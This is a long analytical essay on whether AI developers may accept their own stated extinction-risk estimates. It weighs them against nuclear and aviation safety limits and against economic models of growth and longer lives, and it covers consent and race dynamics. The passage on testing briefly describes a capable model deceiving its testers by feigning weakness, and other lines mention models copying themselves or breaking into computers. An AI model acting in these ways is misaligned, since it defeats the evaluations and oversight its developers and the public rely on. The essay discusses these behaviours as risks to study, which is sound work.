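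Russell says the chief executives are more worried than they let on. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that one of them, whom he would not name, thinks a Chernobyl-scale disaster is "the best we can hope for", because nothing less would make governments regulate. Nobody outside the conversation can check this. If true, it supports the premise, though it also makes that executive seem to be acting less from greed than from a feeling of being trapped.

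Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI researchers can warn of catastrophe and keep building because they have grown used to extreme risk. They make this argument in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the researchers to anesthetists, who for more than two decades lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. The anesthetists had studied the problem extensively, but they thought their death rate was low because they compared it with that of surgery. Simple monitoring standards later cut the anesthesia death rate about a hundredfold.

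Yudkowsky and Soares add that founders tend to be optimists, like a contractor who has never built a bridge but expects to finish the first one on time. They also suspect that many executives only half believe their own warnings. They cite Altman's old remark about the end of the world and the "great companies" that would come first, and argue that someone who really pictured his friends dying would show some grief or horror. They think there was a selection effect too, because the people who fully grasped the danger didn't start AI companies.

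They present much of this as guesswork, and it is hard to test because they can explain either reaction. If an executive seems calm, they can say he only half believes in the danger, and if he seems frightened but keeps going, they can say he has got used to it. Half-belief is also hard to reconcile with the charge of gambling, because someone who doesn't really expect deaths isn't knowingly risking them. People also dispute whether the stated odds are real beliefs. Still, a leader who has publicly put the chance of disaster at 25% can hardly claim later that he didn't know about the risk.

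### How the risk compares with limits in other industries

Hubinger's estimate, over 10% within ten years, is the easiest to compare with engineering limits. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade is a yearly risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets goals for the frequency of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats badly. An NRC policy paper gives the goal as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or one accident for every 10,000 years that a reactor runs. The goal for a large early release of radioactive material is 1 in 100,000, according to *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. The NRC once proposed a stricter figure of 1 in a million for any large release, but its staff studied the guideline and concluded that it couldn't be developed as it stood (NRC, 1998).

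Russell often uses nuclear power as his benchmark, but his numbers vary between reports. Whitworth quotes him as putting an acceptable chance of a meltdown at one in ten million a year, while The New World gives one in a million. Both are stricter than the NRC's goal for core damage, the first by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of 100. Russell may have had newer reactors or a worse accident in mind.

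Russell's limit for extinction risk has varied less. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports his December 2025 testimony that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. He told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". With a limit of 1 in 100 million, that implies a yearly risk of 0.1% to 1%, which puts Hubinger's estimate at the top of Russell's range.

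The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its circular *AC 25.1309-1B* how to calculate the average probability per flight hour of a failure on an airliner. The customary limit for any one failure that would destroy the aircraft is about one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year has a yearly risk of about 3 in a million from each such failure. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

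None of these limits deals with extinction, but a story from the Second World War does. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, a physicist helping to run the American bomb project, that an atomic explosion might conceivably set fire to the atmosphere. Compton is supposed to have decided to abandon the bomb if the chance was above about three in a million. That number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave no number and wrote that the physicists had to conclude firmly that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculation, wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability. Buck may have misunderstood what Compton told her.

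Häggström draws a different lesson from the episode. Three physicists reported that ignition was very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research. OpenAI released the model with the report anyway. The parallel is a little loose because the physicists' report is dated 1946, after the first test in July 1945, so it isn't evidence of what the people in charge had read before the test.

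| Limit | Figure | What it covers | How many times larger the AI risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| US goal for core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | One reactor | 105 |
| US goal for a large early release | 1 in 100,000 a year | One reactor | 1,050 |
| Customary limit for airliners | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One type of failure in one aircraft | 3,500, at 3,000 flight hours a year |
| Bridges, from Yudkowsky and Soares | 1 in 100,000 over fifty years | One bridge | 41,000, if the AI risk also ran for fifty years |
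| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | The whole bomb project | 33,000, using the full 10% |
| Russell's proposed limit | 1 in 100 million a year | Human extinction | About 1 million |

Most of these rows compare very different outcomes. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 counted as core damage and killed nobody directly, while Hubinger's estimate is for the death of everyone. If the size of the loss matters, the first four multiples understate the gap.

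### Objections to the comparison

Engineers can calculate the chance that a reactor fails from records of how often pumps, valves and pipes fail, but no such records exist for superintelligence. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), medical regulators similarly consider the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that this harms a patient, and the number of patients. For superintelligence, only the number of people is known. Russell conceded in his testimony that he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates of AI risk come from. Axios points out that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

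Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high. They are right, though that doesn't make 10% a good estimate. A better test is how wrong the estimate would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If it were a thousand times too high, the true yearly risk would be about 1 in 95,000. AI would then easily meet the goal for reactor core damage and narrowly miss the goal for a large early release. The risk would still be about 1,000 times Russell's limit for extinction, with an expected toll of about 87,000 deaths a year.

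This objection rules out any precise multiple, but it does little to defend the companies. In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, a developer who has no data doesn't get a licence. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, asks that AI developers likewise have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never settled how much risk from AI it will accept, and that this has let developers adopt safety thresholds that nobody can verify.

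It is less clear that any developer could meet such a burden. A drug company can run a trial, but Häggström argues that testing AI models before release has basic flaws. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might deceive its testers, for example by pretending to be weaker than it is. The testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe. If he is right, a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban on the most capable systems for now. Russell suggests starting more modestly, by requiring developers to prove at least that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers, though he says that meeting this requirement would not make a system safe.

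A separate objection is that this compares a whole field with single products. The NRC's goal covers one reactor, and the United States has roughly 90. If each only just met the goal, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year, almost the same as the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's estimate. The NRC also says its safety goals are not meant for specific licensing decisions, so an operator does not have to prove that its reactor meets them.

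This refutes the claim that AI is 105 times as risky as nuclear power. But the outcomes still differ, and a 0.9% yearly chance of wrecking a reactor is tolerable in a way that a 1% yearly chance of losing everyone is not. Dividing the AI risk among products also doesn't make it small. A 10% risk spread evenly over 100 training runs is still about 0.1% per run, roughly 350 times Compton's reported limit.

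A limit on extinction risk has to cover the whole field. If five companies each took a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, humanity would face about five times that risk. Häggström makes this point with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. Aaronson's own is 2%, for AI development as a whole. If every company instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Häggström declines to give his own number but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

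He is also wary of settling the matter by calculating expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance that GPT-5 kills everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, but decision theorists disagree about whether to trust such calculations when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. That problem mostly goes away at 10%, because taking a 10% risk seriously requires no unusual reasoning.

### Whether the public has to agree

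Russell complained to Whitworth that people who want to build AI as fast as possible are risking extinction "without asking us". A doctor who gave a patient a risky treatment without informed consent would be doing wrong even if the treatment worked.

Häggström, who sides with Russell, thinks the medical rule of informed consent wouldn't work for large engineering projects, because it would give everyone affected a veto. A single objector could then block a project, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. Any weaker rule exposes some people to risks they never agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says no country has held such an election.

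Governments impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them. They approve roads, airports and power stations, and the people who opposed them are still exposed to the pollution. AI companies could add that elected governments have heard the warnings and still allow the work, which is a kind of consent. Russell objects to this permission in his roulette remark. He thinks governments are failing in their duty by giving it, and in NDTV he urges them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

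Government permission also justifies less than it seems to. American voters can change American law, but about 96% of the people exposed live in other countries and have no vote on what Anthropic or OpenAI does. A legislature that hasn't banned something may not have addressed it yet. And voters can replace a government that misjudges the risk of a power station, and the next government can close the plant, but nobody can correct a decision that ends in extinction.

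So the companies need approval from some body that can speak for the people at risk, though not from every person on earth. They don't have that approval. Surveys can test whether the public would say yes if asked.

### Who collects the reward and who bears the loss

According to Nolan, Anthropic is preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI is reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Economists call the harm a business does to outsiders a negative externality, as when a factory keeps its profits while the neighbors breathe its smoke.

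Yudkowsky and Soares imagine how a researcher at OpenAI who recognizes the danger might reason. If she quits, OpenAI or Google will probably destroy the world anyway. If she stays, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary and may end up on the winning team. Everyone in her position reasons the same way, and together they cause the disaster that each thinks she can't prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is somewhat overdone but contains some truth. Marks also cites commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as reasons companies keep building.

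AI executives would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but only as careful as they would be if theirs were the only lives at risk. A company that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction adds 83 million expected deaths, while its chief executive personally faces an added 1% chance of dying. Many mountaineers accept those odds for a famous summit, and most people think that is their own business. An executive who accepts them for a fortune and a place in history also imposes them on everyone else. Musk's remark that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome suggests that fear of death does little to restrain some leaders.

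The premise is also only partly right about the gains, because patients and customers would share them with shareholders. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much risk a benevolent planner with no private stake would accept for faster growth, and the answer may be more than zero. Being paid for a risky act doesn't make it wrong, since surgeons are paid to operate. The reward matters mainly because it makes the builders poor judges of whether the risk is worth taking.

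Coxon's departure from Anthropic shows that people can resist strong financial incentives. He left after four months, and employees must stay six before their shares vest. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. That fails here because after human extinction nobody would be left to sue or to collect. Any penalty has to come before the harm, through rules or insurance, which again makes governments responsible.

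### Whether the builders should stop

Häggström concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill everyone. He thinks people outside the companies should tell them to stop, but he doesn't expect them to listen, so he also wants tough regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements. Coxon told his followers that agreements between American companies to pace development had become more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

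These proposals call for stopping together. The companies usually answer that one of them stopping alone would achieve nothing or make matters worse. If that is true, the critics' premises don't show that Anthropic should shut down now. Russell partly accepts this answer. He believes that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but that investors would fire anyone who did so alone. Häggström agrees that rivalry helps explain what the companies do, but says it doesn't automatically excuse them. He likens them to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

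The argument also applies only to some AI development. Hubinger's worry is about superintelligence, so a company could take his estimate seriously and keep selling its existing models. But it could not train superintelligent systems, at least until it had evidence that they were safe and permission from someone entitled to give it.

A company that says it can't stop alone still has to say what it would do if its rivals agreed to stop. Binding limits on every company would remove its stated reason for continuing, so if it lobbied against them, it would be choosing the gamble freely.

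## The view that the benefits justify the risk

Some people think advanced AI could do so much good that a large chance of catastrophe is worth taking, even for someone who could stop every company at once. Amodei, for example, gives a 75% chance to things going "really, really well", and his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) describes what that could look like. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan, and he hopes for economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries. In 2024, Musk told a technology conference in Paris that if AI goes well, nobody will need a job and everyone will have a "universal high income".

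Both men describe benefits, but showing that the risk is worth taking requires weighing those benefits against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by counting lives, and several economists have done it by putting a value on wealth and survival.

### Counting the deaths that delay allows

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects Russell and Bengio's comparison with Russian roulette because someone who puts down the revolver is safe, whereas if humanity puts off superintelligence, about 170,000 people a day will go on dying of disease, old age and other causes.

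In his simplest version, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging and everyone kept the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

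which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates that launching superintelligence would shorten the average life if the risk were above 97%, but Bostrom isn't advising anyone to accept a risk that high. The calculation treats a 1,400-year life as worth 35 lives of 40 years, and he notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. It also counts only people who are already alive, so it leaves out any harm from extinction beyond their deaths. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply, apparently from Bostrom, was that he would not call this the correct moral view, but that it could be one part of a more plausible one.

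Now suppose that humanity can also wait while researchers make AI safer, and that each year of work cuts the risk by a tenth. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting a year lowers it to 18%, a drop of two percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that people have a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so waiting also reduces their 80% chance of surviving the launch by 2.5% of its value, or two points. The two effects almost cancel, and the best wait is only eight months, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five points, while deaths during that year reduce the chance of survival by little more than one. It is then best to wait more than nine years, until the risk is about 19%.

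In Bostrom's model, very slow safety progress favors launching early because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by only 1% of its value each year, an immediate launch is best even when the starting risk is 50%. Faster progress makes a short wait worthwhile. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20% and 3.9 years for 50%.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk". If he means that the risk would roughly halve each year, then by Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 25%, the best wait is nearly three years, and the risk at launch would be about 3%. So someone with Amodei's beliefs can't use this argument to justify launching superintelligence as soon as it is ready.

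Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year also makes short waits look worse than they are. He gets that rate by spreading deaths evenly over a 40-year life expectancy, but most people die old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At this actual rate, waiting a year when the risk is 20% gains two percentage points and loses only 0.6. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so this correction matters less for waits of several decades.

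Bostrom also tries more cautious assumptions. He discounts the future at 3% a year, assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, and values each additional year of life slightly less than the one before. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch is then 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years when it starts at 50%, and the risk at launch is roughly one in five in both cases.

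### How much risk extra wealth can justify

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on longer lives, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) starts with economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used. He then asks how long a planner who wants the best for everyone would keep using it.

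One more year is worth the risk as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones uses a typical estimate of $250,000 for a year of American life. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Since 10% is more than 1% × 6, the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar, so v rises. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

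How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

With γ at 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, so the planner stops after four and a half years at a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2%.

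The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If δ doubles to 2%, then δ × v is 12%, which is more than the 10% growth rate, and the planner goes from taking a one-in-three gamble to never switching the AI on for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

Jones's second model is closer to how AI leaders talk, because in it humanity takes the whole risk at once, when the AI arrives. This planner's break-even probability is 35% when γ is just above 1, 4.9% when γ is 2, and 1.9% when γ is 3.

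Making the AI more productive barely raises the cutoff. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the cutoff with γ at 2 would rise only from 4.9% to 7.1%. If being dead counts as 0 and a year of average American life today counts as 6, then a year of infinitely rich life counts as 7, because each extra dollar adds so little. That gain justifies a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of the same improvement without AI, so the cutoff falls by half, to about 7%.

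The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His planner discounts the future at 1% a year, and adding the death rate gives a combined rate of 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. A life is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years without AI and 1/0.015 = about 67 with it. Ignoring any extra wealth, the break-even risk is 25%, because a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50. Including the wealth from 10% growth raises the cutoff to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when it is 3.

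Medicine is the strongest part of the defenders' case because a healthy 150th year could be as good as a healthy 50th, while more money adds little for a person who already has plenty. Amodei predicts the same doubling of the human lifespan in his essay, and his 25% odds of catastrophe fall just below both of Jones's cutoffs.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a planner chooses between a world without transformative AI, where the economy grows by 1.75% a year, and one where machines do all the work and it grows by 5% to 40%. They think the fastest growth would require people to hand over major decisions to AI, because human judgment would be too slow.

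That handover could go well forever, or the AI could have the wrong goals and kill everyone at once. The AI could also start with good goals that later go wrong, with nobody able to correct it. Or the danger could build up gradually as the economy grows, for example through pollution or new weapons. In the main case, growth is 30%, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would build AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left after the handover. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build it.

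With γ at 1, the cutoff for immediate extinction is 45%, and with γ at 2 it is about 0.001%. Jones's cutoff with γ at 2 is 4.9%, thousands of times higher, even though he assumes slower growth. Most of that gap comes from the models' different assumptions about how good life is today.

Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at the consumption a person needs to survive, and measure all other consumption against that level. They don't say how far above it people live now, but their cutoffs fit a figure of about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks like yearly spending in dollars with subsistence set at one dollar a year. On this scale, with γ at 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could give them, so hardly any risk is worth taking for more. If subsistence were instead a fiftieth of present consumption, the same formula would give a cutoff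 of about 8.8%. Jones's model is better grounded because he fits it to estimates of how much Americans value their lives. The 0.28% figure therefore deserves little weight, though even 8.8% is below the odds Amodei has given.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety, this time with γ at 1, which makes the planner unusually willing to gamble. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. Even after this eightfold cut, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years in an economy growing by 30% a year. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction plus a 1% risk of a fatal failure 50 years later, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety at close to 0% of the world economy.

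### Why the cutoffs differ so much

All of the cutoffs below assume that humanity must build advanced AI now or never, and that catastrophe means extinction.

| Source | Assumptions | Highest risk accepted | Accepts 10%? | Accepts 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years | 33% | Yes | Yes |
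| Jones | 10% growth, γ just above 1 | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Jones | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | No | No |
| Jones | 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | No | No |
| Jones | Infinite wealth, γ = 2 | 7.1% | No | No |
| Jones | 10% growth, lifespans double, γ = 2 | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| Jones | 10% growth, lifespans double, γ = 3 | 26.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, γ = 1 | 45% | Yes | Yes |
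| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | No | No |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, γ = 2 | 0.001% | No | No |

If AI brings only wealth, the answer depends almost entirely on γ. Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates for individuals are above 1. Jones says that with γ at 1 or below, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication he finds unappealing. Both points favor the low cutoffs. But as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, economists estimate γ from ordinary choices about work, saving and money, and nobody knows whether it also describes how much risk to humanity's survival people would accept.

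A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones finds that with γ at 2, if AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, reducing the rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. (The rate can be negative because he subtracts the birth rate from it.) If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

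The 91% depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time. He shows that even without endless population growth, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50% if the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. But if the planet can support only a limited number of people at once, longer lives mean fewer births. The total number of years lived then stays the same, and the planner gains much less from doubling lifespans.

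Bostrom's high cutoffs come partly from leaving out future generations. If future generations count in full, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a delay of a few years is a very small loss by comparison. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper starts from a different view of who counts and doesn't withdraw that argument.

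### Building now or building later

The option of waiting can change these answers greatly. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with γ = 1 would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were never building AI. But if a safe AI could be built later, their formula implies that the same planner would wait about eight years to avoid a 10% risk.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out this choice. He writes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and that calculations like his apply only then. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. According to a correction added in August 2025, the original code had an error, and pauses are worthwhile under some assumptions in the corrected version.

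How long to wait also depends on what waiting puts at risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers only the survival of humanity, so the danger of delay is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilization first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves the odds by more than the chance of such a disaster that year. Binder found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Bostrom's model often favors launching at a much higher risk, around 20%, largely because Bostrom also counts every ordinary death during the wait.

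Defenders reply that a pause could go wrong in practice, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways. A pause could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It could push development into secret military programs or toward less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making AI progress more sudden and dangerous once it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and the benefits would never arrive.

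These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so we can't conclude from them that a pause would do more harm than good. He himself recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, and then pausing briefly before releasing it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to rush development and then pause for 1.3 years. AGI would still launch 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived.

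The plan to race to AGI and then pause is dangerous if the pause never happens. A company that can't stop will have given up years of safety work for nothing. The pause would also come when rivals are close behind and the commercial rewards are largest, which might be the hardest time to stop.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. This reading is only partly fair to Bostrom, who favors speed in many of his scenarios but also writes that nobody controls the timing and that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

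### Whether the benefits need superintelligence

The argument also assumes that safer AI can't provide the benefits. Jones mentions that AI already helps with protein folding and drug discovery, and systems built for such tasks don't need the ability to take over the world. If these systems could deliver most of the medical gains, there would be much less reason to accept a risk of extinction to get the rest.

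Bostrom doubts that AI short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He may be right, but superintelligence would face some of the same delays. Even if it designed a cure for aging in a week, doctors would still need years to find out whether the cure kept people healthy for decades.

He agrees that a medical breakthrough before superintelligence would change his answer. For example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. Someone who defends rapid development therefore has to believe that narrower AI will do little for medicine and that superintelligence will do a great deal.

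Extremely fast growth is harder to separate from the danger. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the economy grows explosively only if people hand over control to AI, and that handover also creates the risk of extinction. More limited AI would still bring some extra growth, and their planner with γ above 1 would lose almost nothing by settling for it, because that planner gains so little from explosive growth.

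### Whether a developer may make the trade for everyone

Even if the gamble is worth taking on average, some people have more to gain from it than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to lose from waiting, while a healthy young person can wait for better odds. Similarly, in Jones's model, poor people gain more from extra consumption and would accept bigger gambles for it than rich people, who should be more cautious.

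That makes the conduct of AI executives harder to explain. They are among the richest people alive, so if γ is 2 or more, additional consumption should be worth almost no risk to them. A leader who keeps building AI while putting the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 25% might expect a much longer life, put great weight on what other people would gain, want a place in history, or mind extinction less than most people do. Growiec and Prettner suspect the last of these, writing that the public appearances and careers of the people likely to decide suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They offer this as an impression and don't measure it.

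Self-interest could also make a leader too willing to take risks. Binder's model suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity. A 60-year-old with 25 years left might reasonably risk them for a chance of living for centuries, but children with 80 years left have much more to lose.

The defenders' best answer to the objection about consent is that delay is also imposed on people who never agreed to it. A patient who dies the year before a cure arrives has lost something without consenting to the wait. The lack of consent therefore counts against both launching and waiting, and critics can't treat waiting as harmless. Bostrom adds that measures of social welfare in the public policy literature often give extra weight to the worst off, and that the same weighting here would favor an earlier launch.

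But a developer would still need approval from some body that can speak for the people at risk. The answer also assumes that the worst off would get the benefits. Bostrom's calculation gives 1,400 years of life to everyone who survives the launch, and he leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries, or between the developers and everyone else. A company that builds AI for the sake of the old, the sick and the poor would have to show how the treatments would reach them.

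## The view that one company's stopping would not lower the risk

AI companies most often defend continued development by arguing that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so a company that stops gives up its influence and leaves everyone as exposed as before. If so, the risk that a company adds by continuing, in the formula with rivals, is zero or even negative. This defense doesn't depend on the gamble being a good one.

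Companies often make three claims without separating them: that rivals in America or China would take the place of a company that stopped, that a careful developer at the frontier makes the others behave better, and that researchers can only learn to make dangerous systems safe by studying them. The claim about rivals can show at most that stopping does no good. To show that building does some good, a company also needs the claim about careful developers or the claim about research.

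### Whether rivals would fill the gap

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. Musk has indicated that he takes part in the AI race because he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

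Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has applied the argument to the United States as a whole. On the day Coxon resigned, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Bessent's argument is a weak reason for any particular company to continue. If Anthropic alone shut down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would still be competing with China. So Anthropic's case for continuing has to rest mainly on its American rivals. That case is plausible, because enough companies can build frontier models that the race would go on without one of them. In 2025 Amodei said that until recently three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had now joined them (Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO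 Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

But "nearly as fast" implies some delay, and a short delay can be worth having. The same proposal estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If a year of safety work halves the risk, six months of it would cut a 25% risk to about 18%. One company's exit would cause a shorter delay, though, and its rivals might not use the time for safety work.

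Amodei himself proposes gaining time by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Democracies would then have a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully. He thinks laws and industry standards could then restrain the race between companies inside the democracies. This already differs from saying that nobody can slow the technology, and by September 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to pace itself.

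It is also unclear whether China would press on regardless. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could hardly imagine two sides slowing down much when the prize is so valuable, though he thought strong evidence of imminent danger from the AI itself might make more cooperation possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that the United States will provoke a race by acting as if one were underway. They add that a country that races may lose anyway, that fear of losing could start a war, and that the winner may be unable to control what it has built. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues against Amodei that a government's repression of its own people doesn't make it a threat to other countries.

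Much of this dispute is about which catastrophe people mean. Amodei's list of dangers includes a dictatorship that uses AI to gain lasting power over the world. If that counts as a catastrophe, a pause that lets China win could raise the total risk. If the catastrophe is an AI system that nobody controls, it matters much less which country builds it first, though a more careful country might build it more safely. When Bessent says nothing else would matter, he is assuming that the winner keeps control of its AI.

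### Whether a careful developer makes the others safer

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his future Anthropic co-founders, because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the years since had been almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building AI. By his account, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. It was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and other companies followed within a few months. It also paid for years of research into the inner workings of models when it had no commercial value, and published the results for rivals to use.

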